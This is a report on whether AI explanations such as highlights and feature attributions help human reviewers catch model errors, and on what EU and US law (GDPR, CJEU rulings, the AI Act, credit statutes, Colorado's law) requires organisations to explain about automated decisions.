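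Atri still sees a practical benefit in fixed, visible thresholds, because an auditor can rerun the system and get the same decisions. But the system scores each clause separately, so its uncertainty reflects only that clause's wording. In Atri's example of a clause for human review, systems should prevent inappropriate access "where feasible", which is vague enough to get a middling score. A clearly worded exclusion of liability could get a high-confidence score and never reach a reviewer, even if a definition on another page had changed its meaning.

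## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Sending a doubtful clause to a lawyer helps only if the lawyer notices when the model is wrong. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether highlights make those errors easier to notice.

### Trust, agreement, accuracy and error detection

These experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people say they rely on a system, and agreement is how often they follow its advice. Accuracy is how often their final decisions are right, and error detection is how often they reject the advice when it is wrong.

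Suppose an invented contract tool gives verdicts on 100 clauses, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and a lawyer reviews them all:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts the lawyer accepts | 68 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts the lawyer rejects | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Agreement with the tool | 76% | 88% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy stays the same, but the lawyer now misses 14 of the tool's errors instead of 8. A company that tracked only how often the lawyer agreed with the tool would think the highlights had helped.

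Trust is a poor substitute for the other three. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so one explains only about 18% of the variation in the other. More trust also isn't always better. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who trusted the system more used its advice more but were less inclined to stand by their own judgment.

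An experiment also has to include some wrong advice to show whether explanations help reviewers catch it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its experiment used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the advice more often would also have made them more accurate.

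### Can people tell when the model will be wrong?

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people with no background in computer vision into nine groups and showed them a network's predictions for photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heatmaps from LIME or similar methods, three saw explanations based on concepts or on changes to the image, and one saw no explanation. The heatmaps, which Akula and Zhu call "attention", show attributions over parts of an image, not a transformer's attention weights. They chose images because earlier studies had found that such heatmaps match what matters to the network, so they had reason to think the heatmaps were faithful.

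Akula and Zhu use "reliance" to mean how well people predicted which images the network would get right and which it would get wrong. This is closer to error detection than to agreement. The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations, while some of the other explanations did better. Heatmaps also didn't help people tell a reliable network from a less reliable one. But Akula and Zhu give no figures for the main comparison, and with about 20 people per group they could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so their evidence is weaker than their title suggests.

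Other experiments had similar results. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), participants had some ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and explanations did not significantly change it. In a setting closer to contract review, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested feature attributions for social media posts. The explanations had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or their agreement with the model.

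### Clinicians and biased models

Professionals might be better at spotting a bad explanation. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI predictions, six with them, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. For the AI cases, 226 clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

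The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. It changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

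| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps lost 2.2 points less than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, as clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have, which is the same kind of mistake a lawyer makes by approving a needless flag.

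This is worrying because the heatmaps did show the fault. Jabbour said the team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray. The study was a web survey of a fairly young group, and clinicians might be more careful with a real patient. Even with an ordinary model, heatmaps may add little. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added. The second increase was not significant.

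### Consumers and credit refusals

For the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge five credit decisions. Participants imagined themselves as the applicant and earned money for right answers. Two decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals:

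- The algorithm used wrong data, a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
- The algorithm relied on one feature and ignored favourable ones, including an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The first described all the data available to the algorithm. The second was the closest to an attribution, listing only the features the algorithm had used, their importance, and whether they helped or hurt the application. The other two combined elements of both, and one of them also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows results for the first explanation, followed by the percentage-point differences from it for the others.

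| | All the data | Features used | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the failure to consider relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Correct across all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

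Feature scores made participants slightly better at spotting wrong data, the only error they could check directly. But the scores also made them worse at noticing flaws in the algorithm's logic, and more confident. This happened even though participants understood the algorithm better in one respect. The share who could name its most important feature was 18 percentage points higher with the scores than with the full list of data.

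Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether feature scores are worse than no explanation. The "right" answers also came from the researchers' simplified model of who would miss a payment, and a real lender might defend some of the refusals counted as wrong.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with a right and a wrong answer. Adding explanations to AI predictions improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). At that effect size, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person with predictions alone about 52.5% of the time, against 50% if explanations made no difference. Predictions and explanations together improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI help,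 so most of the benefit probably comes from the predictions.

Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, which did not differ significantly from the effects of counterfactual explanations or examples. Haag measured only accuracy. If a model is usually right, explanations could produce a gain this small just by making people agree with it more, even if they also missed more of its errors.

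An October 2026 analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine 420 papers on generative AI. They found that working with AI improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation. They call this result exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many other ways. On average, people working with AI still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

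### When explanations helped

As the wrong data in the credit experiment shows, explanations can help only if checking them is quicker than doing the task again. Suppose a lawyer needs six minutes to review a clause together with its definitions, and 20 seconds to read the highlighted words. If the tool flags a payment period as longer than 60 days and highlights "30 days", the lawyer can catch the error in those 20 seconds. If the answer depends on a definition on another page, the lawyer still needs the six minutes, but may skip the full review because of the highlight.

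Explanations can also help if they tell the reviewer something about the case itself. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people judging online posts a written account of the social bias each post implied. Machine-written explanations improved performance on hard toxic examples by 2.4%, and expert-written ones improved it by 7.2%. These explanations are more like justifications than attributions, because they give a reason the reader can compare with the post. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* also found that people without medical training made more accurate decisions about radiology reports when they had explanations.

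*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Written explanations raised it slightly, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing how often people overrode wrong advice.

Telling reviewers the correct answer after each case may matter more than the form of the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies, comparing each human–AI pair with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no such feedback, the pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both, it did 0.30 better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. No study had varied the feedback, so something else about those studies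 might explain the difference. If feedback is the reason, it would be hard for explanations to help in contract review, because a company may not find out for years that a clause its lawyer passed was harmful.

Explanations of a model's overall behavior may also help people more than highlights on single cases. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), participants tried to lower a classifier's confidence by editing texts. With a BERT classifier, highlights on individual texts did not help them, but general word scores from a simple model trained to imitate BERT did. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that explaining an AI's overall logic helped experts judge their own ability at a task, which they need to do when deciding whether to leave the task to the AI.

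### Why highlights don't expose errors

Explanations can lead reviewers to over-rely on AI advice, because they can persuade people even when the advice is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

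Belton and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Extra information can make a simple error harder to find, and people who see how an algorithm decides may check whether it followed its own logic but forget to ask whether that logic makes sense. The second idea fits the finding that adding the exact rule to the combined explanation cut the share of people who challenged the reliance on one feature from 71% to 59%. They caution that they did not design the experiment to test either idea.

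Highlights can also look alike for right and wrong outputs. Suppose 80% of a tool's flags are right, and the highlights look sensible for 90% of the right flags and 85% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 flags, 72 right ones and 17 wrong ones would have sensible highlights. A lawyer who sees a sensible highlight can then be only about 81% sure (72/89) that the flag is right, up from 80%. If only 30% of the wrong flags had sensible highlights, that figure would rise to 92%, and the highlights would be more useful. But even a visible difference doesn't help if reviewers don't act on it, as the clinicians' results with biased models show.

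### A flagged clause with highlighted words

Suppose a lawyer reviews the flag on the invented clause and sees "accepts no liability" and "for any loss whatsoever" highlighted. The explanation would highlight the same words even if the company's policy or a definition elsewhere in the contract made the flag wrong, so the lawyer still has to check the flag against the policy and the rest of the contract.

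Highlights help even less with clauses the tool fails to flag. In the invented classifier, "The supplier accepts no liability, save as required by law" scores 0.30, so it isn't flagged, although it may well be unfair in a consumer contract. If lawyers review only flagged clauses, they won't read this one.

A company that relies on human review could test its reviewers by mixing clauses with known errors into their work, including clauses that the tool wrongly passed, and comparing how many errors they catch with and without highlights. Twenty errors in each condition would be too few, since a fall from 12 caught to 6 could be chance. With 100 in each, a fall from 60 to 30 would be clear. Telling the lawyers afterwards which errors they missed would give them feedback that ordinary contract review rarely provides.

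## What does the law require to be explained?

Legal duties to explain mostly arise when an organisation makes a decision about a person, such as refusing a loan or suspending a worker, although US credit law also protects businesses that apply for credit. A company that flags a clause in another company's contract generally owes that company no explanation. Some duties to explain are owed to the person affected, and others to the people who review or validate the model. None of the rules below mentions SHAP, LIME or attention weights.

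### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

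Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to information. If the person asks, the organisation must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision and explain the decision's significance and likely consequences.

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which left a gap in these rights. The agency could argue that the bank made the decision, and the bank usually didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), closed this gap in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

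The CJEU did not say how strong the influence has to be. If loan officers read every file and approve half of the applicants with low scores, the agency could reasonably argue that its score did not determine the outcomes.

### A refusal over €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the most detailed ruling on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had classed her as unable to afford the contract.

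Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate.

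The CJEU instead held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and show her which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the company could not use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse an explanation.

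The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. In the earlier loan example with the rising model, the lender could tell the applicant that an income of €42,000 instead of €40,000 would have led to approval. The CJEU did not require this kind of explanation in every case.

The judges based the right on its purpose, which is to let someone contest a decision. People can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty slightly more broadly than the corresponding passage of the judgment. It adds that people must be able to understand how the system used their data as well as which data it used. The press release isn't binding, but a duty to explain the procedure seems to lead to the same result.

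The word "actually" matters because a company could clearly explain a calculation that had not produced the decision. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual assessment, and that the right would also cover an explanation of why that assessment differed from the result it had sent CK. In the terms used for attributions, a plausible explanation must also be faithful.

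A company that believes an explanation would reveal its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A lender may therefore have to show a judge much more about its model than it shows the applicant.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

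In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. More than 170 French drivers had complained to the French authority, the CNIL, through a human rights group, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated them when customers gave low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, which cost the drivers income.

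The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The violations took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped them. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the Board published its notice on 8 October. Euronext reported that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.

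The main violation was making the decisions without human involvement where the GDPR requires it, so even a perfect explanation of each deactivation would not have made it lawful.

### Consumer loans since November 2026

Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, now gives loan applicants more specific rights when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. They can ask a person at the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

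Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive also covers decisions that are only partly automated. If software calculates a score and a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant still has a right to an explanation. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. Each EU country must apply its own version from 20 November 2026, so the details depend on national law.

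The directive requires an explanation of the "assessment", which covers more than the model's score. Suppose a model gives an applicant a middling score and the loan officer refuses the loan because of an unexplained gap in the applicant's income. An explanation of the score alone would leave out the reason for the refusal.

### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts CVs among the high-risk uses. Annex III of the Act includes both uses but not ordinary contract review between companies.

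Articles 13 and 14 are about the people who use a high-risk system, not the people it affects. Article 13 requires the company that develops the system (the provider) to make it transparent enough that the organisations deploying it can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a system with no built-in explanation tool could still comply if its users can interpret its output.

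Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The Act mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as something to consider when interpreting the output. Attributions could be among these tools, but the Act doesn't require them.

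The 2026 amendments delayed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore use an older scoring system for years without Articles 13 and 14 applying to it.

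Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human makes the final decision.

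It is unclear whether the amendments also postponed Article 86. The Commission's November 2025 proposal postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the final amendments kept this structure, it has applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could still argue that the right has no effect yet, because the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. The exemption for older systems might also limit the right. Until a court or the Commission settles this, an organisation would take a risk by ignoring requests before December 2027.

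### Does Article 86 cover credit scoring?

Credit scoring is listed in Annex III, so Article 86 can apply to it, but only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation (Article 86(3)). Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 adds for borrowers who are refused credit.

One side argues that other EU law leaves almost nothing for Article 86 of the AI Act to cover in credit decisions. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated credit decisions, and the SCHUFA judgment extends that right to scores on which lenders rely heavily. The Consumer Credit Directive covers decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86 would give the same applicant a third right to much the same information.

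The other side points to the words "to the extent". Mortgage applicants and sole traders seeking business loans can't use the Consumer Credit Directive. If a loan officer also gives real weight to other evidence, the GDPR right may not apply either, and these applicants would then have no equivalent right without Article 86. The two rights also differ in content: Article 86 covers the AI system's role and the main elements of the whole decision, while the GDPR right covers how the automated processing used the person's data.

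The second reading fits the wording better, since "to the extent" suggests comparing the rights in each case instead of excluding credit scoring altogether. But the practical difference may be small for an ordinary consumer loan.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given applicants who are refused credit the right to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either include the reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. Large businesses get less information automatically than consumers do, but they can also request written reasons.

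The statement must give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

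This duty is narrower than the one in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. The lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. It doesn't have to describe the procedure or say what change would have led to approval.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender requires 70 points and refuses an applicant who has 50:

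| Factor | Applicant | Average for applicants at or just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| Payment history | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 75 | 85 |

The first method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The applicant is 15 points behind them on income and 10 behind on payment history, so income is the main reason. The second method compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The gap is then 10 points on income and 25 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason. Both methods are acceptable under the commentary, as is any other method that produces substantially similar results.

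The difference comes from the choice of reference, as it did when the invented clause was compared with an empty clause and then with a template. The lender would probably list both factors if only two were below average, but with 30 factors, the choice of reference could determine which ones the applicant sees.

If a credit score contributed to a refusal, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. The law limits the list to four factors, plus the number of recent credit enquiries if that was also a key factor. These factors explain the score but not necessarily the refusal. An applicant with a good score might still be refused because the loan was too large for their income.

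In two circulars, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, explained how these duties apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they could not use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against choosing the nearest reason from a sample form if that reason was inaccurate or too vague. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

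In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, reportedly including both circulars, which were its clearest official interpretation of how the rules apply to complex models and post-hoc explanations. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, whatever model they use.

### Guidance for bank validators

US bank regulators also have guidance on checking models, separate from the duty to give applicants reasons. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

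The guidance mentions interpretability measures once, in a passage about whether a model's design is sound. Validators may be able to evaluate the underlying theory of some models, but for others it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with other models. The regulators don't specify which interpretability measures they mean or how accurate the measures should be.

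SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and other AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It would cover a neural network that calculates a credit score, but not a large language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and writes a recommendation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version for national banks, announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

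The guidance is not enforceable, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank that skipped interpretability checks would not break the guidance, but it would still have to give refused applicants accurate reasons.

### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about matters such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law also applies when a person makes the final decision, although the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated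 Decision-Making Technology*, refers to decisions that the technology makes.

If the result is bad for the consumer, the organisation has 30 days to provide a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data used. It doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, but it must tell the consumer if it withholds information for that reason.

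Under the Colorado law, a consumer can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have access to enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, its intended use and its important limitations, but the statute doesn't expressly require the organisation to tell the consumer which factors led to the result. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, have authority to change the decision, and not simply default to the system's output. These requirements are close to what a lawyer reviewing a flagged clause would need, although the law doesn't cover that kind of review.

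A lender doesn't have to send a separate Colorado notice if its federal notice also meets the state's requirements. A standard list of reasons for refusal might not be enough, because the lender must also tell the consumer about the technology's role and their rights under the state law.

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify what organisations have to disclose. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and the law creates no new right for consumers to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law's start.

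### The duties compared

| Rule | Who receives the explanation or information | What it must cover | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer whose credit assessment uses automated processing | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | From 20 November 2026, through national law |
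| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | How to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing a high-risk system | The system's capacities, limits and output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, unless the amendments postponed it |
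| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | In force since the 1970s |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A consumer whose credit score contributed to a refusal | The score and the key factors that lowered it | In force |
| SR 26-2 | The bank's own validators | Whether the model is sound, with interpretability measures as one option | Issued 17 April 2026, not enforceable |
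| Colorado SB 26-189, notice | A consumer who received an adverse decision | The decision and the technology's role in it | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| Colorado SB 26-189, human review | The person reviewing the decision | The principal factors behind the output, its intended use and its limitations | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |

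## Do attributions count as evidence of compliance?

An organisation that may have to defend an AI decision will usually keep a compliance file, a record meant to show that it followed the rules. The file can contain several claims about the same decision, and an attribution supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What an attribution can add | What else the file needs |
|---|---|---|
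| The model passed validation | Signs of gross faults, if validators look at many cases | Error rates on new cases like the organisation's own |
| This input influenced this output | An estimate of how much, relative to a stated reference | A test of the estimate on the decision itself |
| The stated reason was the principal reason | A ranking of the inputs | A rule for choosing reasons, and a record of anything a human decision-maker added |
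| The model used no forbidden factor | A warning, if the factor or an obvious substitute has a high score | A comparison of results across groups |
| The decision was correct | The words or figures to check first | The facts, and the policy or law that applies to them |

The claim about the principal reason is hard to support with attributions alone. In the invented clause, "accepts no liability" has a Shapley value of 0.417 and "for any loss whatsoever" has 0.217, but deleting either phrase clears the flag. A company that named only the first phrase as its reason would omit a phrase that the flag depended on just as much. If a person made the final decision, the principal reason might be something that wasn't in the model's input.

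A low attribution for a protected trait doesn't rule out discrimination either. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use sex and gives an approval score of 0.7 to people who work full-time and 0.5 to people who work part-time. Half of the applicants are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men work part-time. The marginal version of SHAP gives sex an attribution of exactly 0 for every applicant, but women score 0.54 on average and men score 0.66. The conditional version gives sex an attribution of −0.03 for a woman who works part-time, which could make an auditor think that the model uses sex. An auditor can find the gap without attributions by comparing the two averages. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on whether the lender can justify relying on working hours.

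Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, warns that seemingly neutral data can bring race or gender into a credit score. He points to a safeguard in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about the applicant's finances. A list of the model's inputs is a better way to check compliance with this limit than an attribution.

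### The case for attributions

Attributions have practical advantages as records. Anyone with the same model, input and settings can reproduce the scores, as long as the method is exact or the company recorded its random seed. They can also require little computation. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, computes exact Shapley values without trying every combination of features. A lender with such a model could store the scores for every application.

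Unlike an error rate, an attribution is specific to one decision. If an applicant's file includes someone else's debt, a high score for debt shows the applicant which entry to check. Whichever reference input is used, attributions can also expose gross faults, such as a model's reliance on one supplier's letterhead.

A strange attribution is a good reason to investigate a model, but a sensible one is weak evidence that the model is sound, because even networks trained on random labels have produced sensible-looking attribution maps.

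### Ranking methods against the AI Act

In April 2026, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul compared ten explanation methods to see which best fit the EU's AI Act (*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*). Each method had appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. They rated each one from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether its explanations include only features that influenced the output, whether they leave any of those features out, and whether similar inputs get similar explanations. They used ChatGPT to produce the first ratings, then revised all of them after checking the literature.

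A legal expert on the team decided which properties each part of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The properties form three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and a method's score for each group is

group score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 5) ÷ sum of weights

The total is the average of the scores for the groups that the provision requires. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, SHAP's ratings are 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for using few features. Its group scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80. The study excludes methods of the wrong type, so a method that explains only single decisions can't qualify for documentation of the whole model.

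| Part of the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations for affected people | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, information for users and overseers | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

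Anchors looks for a simple rule under which the decision stays the same for most similar inputs. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build rules, and partial dependence plots show how the average output changes with a feature. By the same formula, LIME would score only 0.40 for Article 86.

The averaging is a problem because it lets Anchors' short rules lift it to second place, even though it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the study treats as mandatory under Article 86. SHAP's lead depends on its two ratings of 5 for faithfulness, which are hard to reconcile with the models described earlier that use a feature whose SHAP value is always zero. If both ratings were 3, SHAP's total would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors. The rankings held when Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this does not test the ratings themselves.

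Sovrano and colleagues say their scores are meant to help people choose a method and are not proof of compliance. Even a perfect ranking of methods wouldn't show that a bank had explained a particular refusal accurately. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) had already derived requirements for explanations from European law. Sovrano and colleagues list that paper among earlier work that did not systematically match methods to legal requirements.

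### Górski's case for justification

Górski argues that technical explanations are not enough for consumers, whichever method produces them. He calls the result "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company complies on paper but the consumer gains nothing. An applicant told that being 55 contributed 40% to a loan refusal still wouldn't know whether the lender had a good reason to count age, or what to do next. Górski cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages with the most relevant parts marked.

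Górski's argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired during the case. A Polish court may consult an expert, but the expert's opinion isn't binding, and the court can't give it as its only reason. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. On this view, a proper explanation might be that the bank's policy limits loan repayments to 40% of income and that this applicant's repayments would be 46%.

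Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to make them more reliable. He is right that people need reasons they can argue with, but a justification may not reflect what produced the decision. For example, such a system could write a good defence of a refusal that resulted from a mistyped income.

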